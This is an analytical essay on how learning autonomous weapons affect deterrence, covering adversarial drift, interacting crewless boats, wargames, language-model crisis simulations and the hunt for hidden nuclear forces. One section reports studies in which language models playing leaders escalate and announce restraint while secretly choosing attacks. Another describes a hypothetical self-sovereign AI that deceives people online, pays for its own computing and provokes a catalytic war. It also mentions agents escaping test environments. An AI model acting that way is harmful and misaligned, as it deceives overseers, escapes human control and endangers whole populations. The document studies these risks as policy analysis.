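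A state can also mislead its own system. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that tracked the balance of forces and was supposed to warn leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking a first-strike advantage. The program's output reinforced that belief during the tense early 1980s, and Soviet leaders were unlikely to see this as a fault because the output confirmed what they already thought.

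### A border that moves

The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose a border defence system tolerates foreign patrols up to 10 kilometres inside a disputed frontier and fires on any that go further. To avoid needless clashes, its designers have it raise the limit by 5 per cent each time a patrol enters and leaves harmlessly. The rival can then keep raising the limit by sending harmless patrols.

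| Harmless probes | Limit without a cap | Limit with a fixed cap of 12 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 km | 10.0 km |
| 3 | 11.6 km | 11.6 km |
| 4 | 12.2 km | 12.0 km |
| 14 | 19.8 km | 12.0 km |

After 14 probes the limit has roughly doubled (10 × 1.05¹⁴ ≈ 19.8), although no single step was as much as a kilometre. The rival can now bring a force almost 20 kilometres into the territory before anything fires. Nobody on the defending side decided to give up this ground, and the system worked as designed. A fixed cap of 12 kilometres would stop the limit from moving further at the fourth probe, and after that only a person could move it.

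A cap has drawbacks too. The rival still gains 2 kilometres, and once it finds the cap, it can stay just inside that limit indefinitely. If the situation changes and 12 kilometres becomes the wrong distance, the system will keep enforcing it until someone intervenes. Even so, the loss is limited, and the defending government knows the limit in advance.

The limit also needs a floor. If each hostile act by a patrol lowered the limit by 5 per cent, 14 such acts would reduce it to about 4.9 kilometres, and a patrol that had been safe at 8 kilometres would come under fire. A third party that wanted a war might stage such incidents. The second premise therefore needs both a cap to keep the threat credible and a floor to keep restraint credible.

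Repeated harmless activity can lead people, as well as learning weapons, to overlook a real threat. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked across it in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise. Learning weapons should therefore be compared with human guards, who also get used to repeated activity. A weapon may be easier to protect from this than a guard, because its designers can set a limit that experience won't change. But a rival that works out how to mislead one weapon may be able to mislead every weapon running the same software.

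Uncertainty about where the line is may deter a rival, and it might explain the MPs' answers. Someone who accepts Schelling's second kind of threat might therefore object that a changing system deters better. But the rival in the border example is not uncertain, because it is moving the line itself and learns more from each probe. If the system did change unpredictably, the rival would no longer know which behaviour was safe and would have less reason to hold back.

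### Letting only perception learn

One proposed remedy is to let a system learn to recognise things while people keep the rules on force fixed. Lowther and McGiffin's later proposal roughly follows this approach. AI would interpret sensor data, such as the heat of a possible missile launch, while the president's choices would determine the response to each kind of attack. They borrow the idea from a design for autonomous naval vessels. Even they do not want a nuclear system that keeps learning how to respond. In their first article, they called learning the biggest challenge because a system cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars as it can from repeated games of Go.

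This division has advantages for deterrence. People can read, debate and approve a rule such as "never fire on a patrol less than 8 kilometres inside the frontier", which they can hardly do with millions of parameters. An adversary can't change the rule by sending harmless probes, and developers can still improve recognition as camouflage and weather change.

If a fixed rule g is applied to the output of a learned perception model f, the system's action on an input x is g(f(x)). The action can therefore change when f changes, even if g stays the same.

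Suppose the border rule says to fire on armed vehicles more than 12 kilometres inside the frontier, and treats a vehicle as armed if the model scores it at least 0.90. A certain type of covered truck scores 0.93. The rival sends dozens of these trucks across the border empty, and developers add the footage to the next round of training. The new model scores the same type of truck at 0.86. The rule has not changed, but the rival can now drive such a truck 30 kilometres inland with troops in the back without being fired on.

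The matching step in the nuclear proposal has the same weakness. If an update leads the system to classify an attack as large when the previous version would have classified it as limited, the system will select a different response, even though the president's choices have not changed. In that sense, the system's classification of the attack partly determines the decision.

Lowther and McGiffin would have several algorithms of different designs assess the same data, and would require human involvement if they disagreed. If three algorithms each mistake harmless data for an attack once in 100 cases, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million cases. But if a flaw in their shared training data makes all three wrong together once in 1,000 cases, their different designs will have given little protection. Requiring agreement also makes the system less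 likely to confirm a real attack. If each algorithm independently detects 99 per cent of attacks, all three will agree on only about 97 per cent. An adversary could also cause a disagreement on purpose, which would return to people the decision that automatic mode was supposed to take away from them.

It is more reliable to base the rules on things that instruments can measure without a learned model. Perimeter's sensors detected light, radiation and pressure, whereas the screen in front of Petrov displayed "launch" when the satellite had recorded only a flash. A border system can measure how far each vehicle has travelled and alert a person when any vehicle crosses a strict limit, however the model classifies that vehicle. This works less well when the important fact has to be interpreted, such as whether a crew is surrendering, and learning is also most useful in those cases.

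When perception has to change, regression tests need to cover what the whole system does as well as what it recognises. Testers can replay recorded encounters through the old and new versions and examine every case where their actions differ. Reviewers should also ask who could have produced the new training data. A rival's army can choose to send dozens of empty trucks, so they are weak evidence that the next one will be empty.

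A weapon that learns in service changes between replays, so its fixed rules give much less assurance about what it will do. A government could suspend all updates when a crisis begins, so that its threats and assurances apply to a system that stays the same throughout the crisis. But the weapon's perception would then be trained only on peacetime data, which the rival has had years to influence.

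## Autonomous systems reacting to each other in a crisis

A government that suspends updates when a crisis begins knows which software its own weapons are running, but it cannot suspend updates to its rival's weapons, which may be only a few hundred metres away. The third premise is that weapons which learn responsibly do not escalate when they meet other systems. Testing each side's weapons separately cannot establish this, because escalation may result from how they react to each other.

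### How two sound systems can escalate

Suppose two rival states each patrol a disputed strait with a crewless boat. State A's boat aims its targeting radar at anything that comes within 500 metres. State B's boat jams any targeting radar aimed at it and turns its gun towards the source. Each state has tested its own boat and considers the boat's rules defensive.

| Time | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
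| 0 seconds | B's boat comes within 500 metres of A's | A wave pushed it |
| 1 second | A's boat aims its radar at B's | Its rule for close contacts |
| 2 seconds | B's boat jams the radar and turns its gun | Its rule for being targeted |
| 4 seconds | A's boat fires | In its training data, boats that jammed at this range went on to attack |
| 5 seconds | B's boat fires back and alerts 20 others | Its rule for self-defence |

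A wave has led the two boats to exchange fire, though neither has malfunctioned or drifted. The boats react faster than people can intervene, so an officer who needs a minute to understand an alert will find out afterwards. No pause applies to both boats. A's boat has also never encountered B's current software. B added the jamming last month, and A's training data come from older encounters in which only attackers jammed.

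Frequent learning makes this last problem worse. If both states release a new version every month, each will release 12 in a year, which makes 144 possible pairings. A's developers can test against imitations of B's boat, but B keeps the real software secret and will probably have changed it by the time A obtains a copy.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes the same danger on a larger scale, with two hypothetical swarms of autonomous weapons close together in a severe political crisis. The control software would have to respond to signs of an attack within a split second, by evading or by counter-attacking before its swarm was lost. An unexpected manoeuvre, a simple fault or sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could set off an exchange of attacks.

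Developers can simulate many possible opponents and remove rules that escalate against most of them, so Altmann and Sauer go too far in thinking that nobody could test or train for such encounters beforehand. A simulation in which harmless boats sometimes jammed would have exposed the flaw in A's boat. But simulation can't rule out an opponent that nobody thought of.

They also point out that this kind of escalation requires autonomous weapons on both sides. They expect the weapons to spread, since autonomy is mostly software, which is easy to copy or steal. A state that fields them first may therefore see little of the danger until its rivals field them too.

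### The flash crash

The best-known cases of programs escalating together come from markets. Altmann and Sauer recount that in April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other. In a simplified version, one program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival, and the other always charges 27 per cent more. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.27, or about 1.257, so a $50 book passes $20 million after 57 rounds. Either rule would be harmless against a seller who set prices by hand.

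The usual analogy for autonomous systems reacting to each other in war is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators concluded that it began with one large sale of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The seller's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers who wanted to keep the contracts were left. An automatic safeguard then halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

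The crash is good evidence that programs with sensible separate purposes can cause a disaster together, but it makes such a disaster look easier to stop and reverse than it would be between states. A financial exchange can halt all trading at once with safeguards called circuit breakers, and it can cancel trades. Altmann and Sauer stress that no comparable authority exists between states. A navy that pauses can't be sure that its rival will pause too, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. They add that even with such an authority, small crashes and interventions were happening daily in the markets when they wrote.

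The analogy can overstate how quickly a clash would escalate. A sell order takes effect at once, whereas a ship may need hours to reach a battle and a drone soon runs out of ammunition. These physical limits would slow many clashes after the first exchange and give governments time to intervene. The limits offer less protection when large forces are already within range of each other, or against cyberattacks.

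### Whether leaders would give up control

Horowitz examined the problem of speed in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the subject, explains that he used military history and earlier security research to ask how autonomous weapons might affect arms races, crises and escalation during a war. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his view that conventional uses of autonomy could pose a large risk to stability in a crisis. A state that fights at machine speed may win or lose sooner. If a government fears a sudden defeat, waiting looks more dangerous, so it becomes more willing to strike first, even before any machine has fired.

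The main reply, from Horowitz, is that leaders want to keep control of escalation. He adds in his 2026 article that greater risks could make decision-makers more careful about where they use algorithms and where they keep people. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that a military has good reason to keep a person in charge, because fast weapons might destroy its own forces before anyone could stop them.

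This reply is more convincing in peacetime than in an arms race. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that his country would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move too fast for humans to react, as in cyber warfare. But Altmann and Sauer quote him conceding that it might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete. Two governments that both prefer human control could still give it up because each fears that the other will do so first.

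The reply also depends on leaders recognising an escalating system. In the strait, each government approved a few defensive rules, which led to escalation only when the two sets interacted.

### The RAND wargame

Leaders may give up some control on purpose. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) includes a wargame in which players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve. This resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance".

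The game imagined a conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, published an account of the moves in December 2020. The United States and Japan first held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched at first, then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The blockade baffled the American side and failed.

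China next began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

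RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Foundation's account puts more weight on two causes other than speed: the American players did not understand the purpose of the AI-directed blockade, and China may have thought it could attack unmanned targets at little risk. People died in the submarine hunt that followed. In this game, both sides went from attacking unmanned targets to attacking crewed ones, but how much a drone's loss provokes its owner is a separate empirical question.

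RAND also concluded that escalation should be least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, since people can hold back and losses are easier to bear. It should be most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The United States and Japan were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. A drawback of the American and Japanese approach was that it left China to decide when the conflict would get worse.

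This was one exploratory game, and other players might have chosen differently. Neither China nor the United States had deployed such forces on a large scale, so the game depended on assumptions about how the machines would behave. The game is useful for identifying ways a war could escalate, but not for estimating how likely they are.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have since simulated crises in which language models, the AI behind chatbots, make the decisions. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run the military and foreign policy of different nations. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that another model simulated the results of each action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions were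 still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear ones were rare. The university research institute Stanford HAI notes that the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained on human feedback. Those models are now obsolete, but Fujimoto and Benz report similar findings from a 2025 study of 12 newer ones.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

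The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the models only verbal descriptions of the actions, but scored each one. Nuclear signalling, such as an alert, began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear strikes at 850. All-out nuclear war scored 1,000. Occasionally an accident rule replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

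Nine games had no stated deadline and twelve did. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups.

| GPT-5.2's results | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest action score | 175 | 900 |
| How often it reached 450 or above | 17% | 100% |
| All-out nuclear war | Never | Twice |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after the model had chosen an action scored at 725 in one game and 950 in the other. Its opponents had also come to predict restraint. On the final turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, citing that model's record on earlier turns of doing less than it announced. GPT-5.2 instead launched an attack at the deadline, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

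Payne can't be sure that the deadlines caused the change, because they were built into scenarios, such as the possible fall of a regime or fear of a first strike, that might make a leader more aggressive even without a deadline. The sample is also small. Some prompts encouraged boldness, for example by telling the model that an opportunity might not come again.

News coverage focused on another figure, the finding that models turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats this finding but argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats. In Payne's results, 95 per cent is the share of games with at least one tactical nuclear use, not the share of decisions.

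The most useful results for the third premise come from different pairs of models playing the same scenario, which tested an alliance. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side scored above 125. When it played Claude, the highest score was 575, and when Claude played Gemini, it was 850. Each result comes from a single game, but a tester who had seen GPT-5.2 play only itself might have thought it safe with any opponent. The models were also poor at de-escalating. They sometimes reduced the violence, but in all 21 games none chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

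Payne had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional 2026 crisis between the United States and China. The scenario was built around a hypothetical AI-enabled weapon, with an American carrier group facing a large number of small Chinese militia boats. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but the study also found considerable overlap between their answers, so the difference is easy to exaggerate.

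The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), examines single decisions, with no opponent to react. It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation, in versions that vary the country and the wording. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, two Chinese models were at the extremes: ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM in 23 per cent. Most of these choices were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

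These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because they are measured per decision rather than per game. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once (1 − 0.981³¹). The remaining gap may be due to accidents, deadlines and rivals that hit back, as well as different models and prompts.

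Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, with only the order of the options changed, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The multiple-choice format makes answers easy to compare but leaves out much of what a real adviser might suggest, such as sending an envoy. The questions also have no correct answers, so choosing nuclear options more often does not by itself prove worse judgement.

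In these studies, a language model playing a leader is given a description of a crisis and generates text about credibility and resolve. The software on a fielded patrol boat instead classifies radar contacts and applies rules, so the studies' rates of nuclear use don't indicate how often two such boats would shoot at each other. The rates are more relevant to software that advises commanders, which Jensen and colleagues expect to influence decisions even if people always make the final choice.

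The lessons about testing transfer better. A system that shows restraint in a test without time pressure may behave differently under a deadline, so testers should include deadlines. They should also try many opponents and repeat each encounter, since one peaceful run may be luck. A weapon with fixed rules will usually be more consistent than a language model, but small differences in what its sensors detect can still make the same encounter unfold differently.

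### Wars that a third party starts

A third party may also set the two sides' systems against each other to deliberately provoke a war between them, known as a catalytic war. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Cold War strategists mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would provoke such a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. This never happened, but the Institute argues that digital deception has made it more plausible. In 2016 a false news report said that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, before Israel's defence ministry exposed the report as false.

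The Institute also describes a group that launches cyberattacks on two rival states and makes each attack look like the other state's work. The timing matters a great deal, because the same evidence can leave a government much more suspicious of its rival in a crisis. Suppose investigators find evidence that is twice as likely if a third party was responsible as if the rival was. A government that initially saw a 30 per cent chance that the rival was responsible would lower its estimate to about 18 per cent. In a crisis, a government that started at 90 per cent would lower its estimate only to about 82 per cent.

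Autonomous weapons could make the third party's task easier, because fooling a sensor may be enough. In the strait, a smuggler with a cheap jammer could have made A's boat fire on B's. Developers can reduce this risk by testing weapons against fake signals, and good logs would help both governments find out what happened. But investigators may need days to read the logs, which is too slow to stop a clash between boats that react in seconds.

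In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) considers what would happen if the third party were an AI system. By self-sovereign AI he means a system that can earn money, pay for its own computing and keep running without human involvement. It might hire a militia to start violence on a disputed border. It could also pose online as a human expert on one state's missiles, build a record of accurate reports and then publish false evidence of a nuclear deployment during a crisis. Even if it did not seek a war, it might benefit from a crisis between two nuclear powers that were both trying to regulate the computers it depended on. It would not have to enter any nuclear command network.

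The idea is speculative, and Panda accepts that the plausibility of his scenarios depends on assumptions about how such systems behave and what they run on. He thinks a self-sovereign system is getting closer, citing AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026, but he does not identify an existing one. People could also use most of the methods he describes, so checking information with independent sources and calling the rival directly would help whether a person or an AI system was using them.

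Deterring the third party would be harder. A small state that tried to start a war between larger ones would risk retaliation if they found out, but an AI system has no territory or population to threaten, and it might keep copies of itself in several countries. Even exposing the system might not end the crisis because, as Panda notes, a frightened government might believe that its rival was controlling it.

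### Built-in delays and human approval

Responsible learning requires people to keep authority over force. A person who approved the boats' rules months earlier has kept that authority only formally. For the third premise to hold, designers also have to limit how a weapon may respond to another machine.

One way is to copy the circuit breaker and make the weapon wait before it fires. In the strait this would work even if only A did it, because B's boat fires only in reply. More generally, one side can sometimes damp a spiral by responding less strongly than it was provoked. But a delay can also be fatal. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second that appears 15 kilometres away will arrive in 50 seconds, so a ship that must wait a minute cannot fire at it in time.

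Designers can reduce this drawback by treating interception and counter-attack differently. A ship's software could shoot down an incoming missile immediately, but need an officer's approval to fire at whatever launched it. Intercepting a missile kills nobody on the other side and gives the rival little reason to escalate. This arrangement protects the ship from the first shot, but the launcher may fire again while the officer is deciding.

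Human approval also becomes harder as the number of weapons grows. An officer who takes ten seconds to judge each target needs almost 17 minutes for 100 targets. In a swarm attack, the officer would have to approve whole groups at once or accept the software's advice with little checking, which makes automation bias more likely. Jamming could also cut all communication between the officer and the weapons.

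Altmann and Sauer recognise that a delay of even a few seconds could mean defeat in some situations, and RAND's game shows a broader disadvantage, the loss of initiative. But the initiative China gained was largely the power to make the conflict worse, and by the end its aircraft carriers were possible targets. A government that mainly wants to avoid a larger war may reasonably accept some military disadvantage to keep people in control of its weapons, though it will find this harder if it expects to lose the first battle.

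Keeping opposing swarms farther apart can give each side more time before they meet, without slowing the weapons. Two swarms approaching each other at 50 metres a second each will meet in 10 seconds if they start 1 kilometre apart, but in 200 seconds if they start 20 kilometres apart. Keeping them apart requires cooperation, since either side can close the gap. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement to limit or prevent encounters between swarms, but think states with such weapons would reject it because they would lose too much military capability. Altmann and Sauer prefer a complete ban on autonomous weapons.

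Horowitz proposes a more modest measure, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It would give militaries a forum for sharing information about the learning systems they deploy. Governments could use the forum to agree on safe distances in advance and to explain an accident before a rival decides how to respond, but talks could not stop a clash that lasts five seconds.

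Some experimental evidence supports outside help of this kind, though only from language models. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 high-stakes two-player problems, including whether to limit autonomous weapons. The models failed to choose the best action for both players together in 39 per cent of cases. Of the five rule changes tested, mediation helped most. Rival militaries would first have to agree on a mediator, and the mediator could act only as fast as the weapons allowed.

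A state can also take precautions without its rival's agreement. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a tabletop game run by two American research organisations, CNAS and the Hoover Institution. The expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and crewless vessels even if China rejected or broke them. This was the players' judgement, and the game did not measure whether such rules reduce accidents. The strait example partly supports their conclusion. If A's boat had needed approval to fire, the wave would have led to a jammed radar and probably a diplomatic complaint. But the rule would not have helped if B's next update had taught its boat to shoot first.

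## Whether learning systems can find hidden nuclear forces

A drone that needs an officer's approval to fire can still endanger a rival by reporting what it sees. If drones can follow all of a state's missile launchers, the state may fear losing its ability to retaliate even if no drone ever fires. This danger grows as the tracking improves, so careful learning does little to support the fourth premise, that weapons which learn responsibly do not create the danger.

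### Five steps to a disarming strike

An attacker already knows where a rival's missile silos are, but mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding. A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries and fires a missile, and in a crisis it leaves its base and moves between hiding places. A missile submarine may patrol millions of square kilometres of ocean. An attacker has to complete five steps to destroy either one.

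| Step | Against a mobile launcher | Against a submarine | What learning can improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice a vehicle on a road or under trees | Pick up a faint sound | A model can search far more data than analysts can |
| Identify | Tell it from a tanker truck or a decoy | Tell it from a trawler or a whale | A model can recognise subtle patterns |
| Track | Follow it through traffic, tunnels and bad weather | Stay within range for days | A model can combine many sensors and predict routes |
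| Relay | Send its position to a weapon | Get a message out of the water | Very little |
| Strike | Hit it before it moves away | Reach it before it can fire | A model can guide the weapon at the end of its flight |

Learning helps most with the first three steps, which depend on interpreting large amounts of data. But if each step works 99 per cent of the time, all five succeed only about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵). Perfect identification would raise this to about 96 per cent (0.99⁴).

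In practice, attackers have done far worse. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition flew about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. Rafael Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle*, quotes an official survey that could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of what the aircraft hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on their sensors.

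### The argument that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making nuclear forces harder to protect. Counterforce means attacking a rival's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. In the Belfer Center's summary of their article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. Two warheads would destroy the silo about 99 per cent of the time if their failures were independent. Silos therefore offer less protection than they did, so deterrence depends more on hidden forces.

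Lieber and Press think mobile nuclear missiles are also vulnerable, and use North Korea as their example. They calculate that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Four drones outside its borders and four inside could watch about 97 per cent of the roads continuously.

Loss objects that the calculation covers seeing a road but not recognising a launcher on it. AI could do the recognising, but developers have few images of real launchers and many of other trucks. If 10 out of 10,000 training images show launchers, a model that never reports one is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Developers can penalise missed launchers more heavily, but the model will then tend to report more tanker trucks as launchers.

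Loss's doubts about identification carry less weight now, because he was writing about the image recognition of 2019, which has since improved a great deal. The question of scale remains. Lieber and Press admit in a footnote, as Ludvik (2017) notes in *Article Review 88*, that their North Korean results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Russia is about 140 times the size of North Korea, and drones inside its borders would have to survive much stronger air defences.

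Horowitz stresses that delay is another problem, because the attacker has to track all the moving launchers at once. Fifty satellite passes a day leave an average gap of 29 minutes, in which a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 19 kilometres. It can travel another 10 kilometres if the missile takes 15 minutes to arrive. The attacker's aim does not have to be exact, because a nuclear blast can wreck a truck some distance away, and drones that kept watching the launcher could correct the aim. But the attacker would then have to keep many drones flying and connected over hostile territory while the rival was trying hardest to jam them and shoot them down.

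### Finding submarines

The best evidence that submarines can be found is from the Cold War. According to the Belfer Center, the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Ludvik replies that the Soviet cases show only how vulnerable submarines once were, and that people outside government cannot know how vulnerable today's submarines are because of secrecy.

Machine learning can help navies search for submarines. Navies rely mainly on passive sonar, which listens for the sounds that ships and submarines make, and machine learning is well suited to picking out faint patterns from noise. CIMSEC's *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI* explains that private companies have invested little in this area, so the US Navy would have to pay for it. Horowitz describes Task Force Ocean, an American programme that set out to collect ocean data and train software to track submarines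 better than people can.

The sea limits what that software can achieve. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a drone that hears a submarine has to surface, use a buoy or send its report by sound, which is slow and may reveal the drone. The drone also runs on a battery, and the power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed. If a submarine doubles its speed, a drone following it drains its battery about eight times as fast. Most missile submarines have nuclear reactors and do not face this problem.

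Fixed sensors do not have to keep up with a submarine, but a navy would need many of them. If each can detect a submarine within 10 kilometres, covering a patrol area of 5 million square kilometres takes about 16,000 sensors. A navy would need fewer if it placed them where submarines have to pass, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz thinks that even this would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. A sensor line also detects a submarine only as it passes. A day later, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 180,000 square kilometres.

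*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with the two researchers, emphasises that an attacker has to find every submarine at the same time. This requirement protects a large fleet better than a small one. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each submarine, independently of the others, it has about a 66 per cent chance of finding all of four (0.9⁴). Britain may have only one on patrol, in which case the chance is 90 per cent. Launchers are easier to find than submarines, but there are usually many more of them.

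AI might also weaken these physical limits by speeding up research. Generous and colleagues list finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles as a problem that suits large numbers of AI agents, because checking a proposed solution takes few resources, even if most proposals fail. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) also consider whether scientific advances could make obsolete the submarines that navies expect to use for decades. Jason Pruet worked on both papers, so they are not independent opinions.

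The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce, which could make a disarming strike realistic. At a million dollars each, the 16,000 sensors would cost $16 billion, or $1.6 billion after a tenfold reduction. Cheaper sensors would still have trouble communicating under water, though the same research might also improve batteries and communications.

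The argument that learning systems could expose hidden nuclear forces depends heavily on a gap between the two sides, and the danger is greatest when one is well ahead and the other cannot respond in time. If both could build ten times as cheaply, the defender could buy more submarines and decoys while the attacker bought more sensors. Horowitz accepts that tracking would become a greater risk if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed, so his doubts about it depend on how quickly the technology advances as well as on physics.

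### AI that helps the hider

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, think that AI may help the side hiding missiles more than the side hunting them. They point to generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fake examples, another learns to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. The technique became known for producing photographs of people who do not exist. A military could use it to design decoys and false radio traffic that resemble a real missile unit, or to arrange real equipment so that neither people nor software can interpret it.

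The main argument for favouring the hider is that it has better data. A state can photograph its own launchers from every angle and test its decoys against its own models. The attacker has to learn from incomplete observations, some of which the hider has staged.

Suppose a state hides 100 launchers among 900 convincing decoys, and the attacker has 300 weapons that never miss. If the attacker can't tell launchers from decoys and fires at random, it destroys about 30 launchers. If its model classifies both correctly 90 per cent of the time, it labels 90 launchers and 90 decoys as real. The attacker can destroy all 180 and fire its other 120 weapons at random at the remaining targets. Eight or nine launchers would still survive, but the decoys would have lost most of their value. Whether AI helps the hider therefore depends on whether the hider's models or the attacker's improve faster, and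 Geist and Blumenthal offer no field test to settle this.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) summarises a more recent RAND report that also recommends that the American military use AI for deception. Geist co-wrote the report, so it develops the same view more than it independently confirms it.

Geist and Blumenthal expect widespread deception to make the world more "jittery", because states could no longer judge the military balance. That worry is well founded for conventional forces, but an attacker's uncertainty helps preserve a second-strike capability. Kent's finding that hidden extra missiles can be stabilising follows the same logic.

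### How many launchers survive

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker finds each one independently with the same probability and destroys every launcher it finds.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance of finding all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

If a tracking system has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, it would find all of them only about once in 170 attempts. Even at 99 per cent, the attacker would probably miss at least one.

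These figures assume that the attacker finds or misses each launcher independently. Suppose instead that the rival hides all its launchers under one type of camouflage net, and the attacker's model either can detect launchers under it or cannot. If there is a 95 per cent chance that the model finds every launcher and a 5 per cent chance that it finds none, each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being found, and five still survive on average. But the chance of finding all 100 is now 95 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent.

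Reality is probably between these extremes. Suppose the system finds each launcher with a probability of 0.99 in good conditions, which hold 90 per cent of the time, and 0.59 in bad conditions. The average is again 0.95, but the chance of finding all 100 is about 33 per cent. The launchers' chances of being found are unlikely to be independent, because launchers often share camouflage, roads and routines, and one model may search for all of them. A state can reduce the danger by hiding its launchers in several ways, so that one improvement in the attacker's software does not expose them all.

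Careful testing can make this worse. Responsible developers would test their model against new camouflage, log its mistakes and compare its reports with other sensors. In the last example, an attacker could use the results to tell good conditions from bad, and so know when a strike was most likely to succeed. An attacker with a poorly tested system might be too unsure to try. Horowitz warns of the opposite danger, that leaders who trust AI surveillance too much may take chances in a crisis. Careful testing makes a government less likely to attack in the false belief that it can disarm its rival, but more likely to know when it can.

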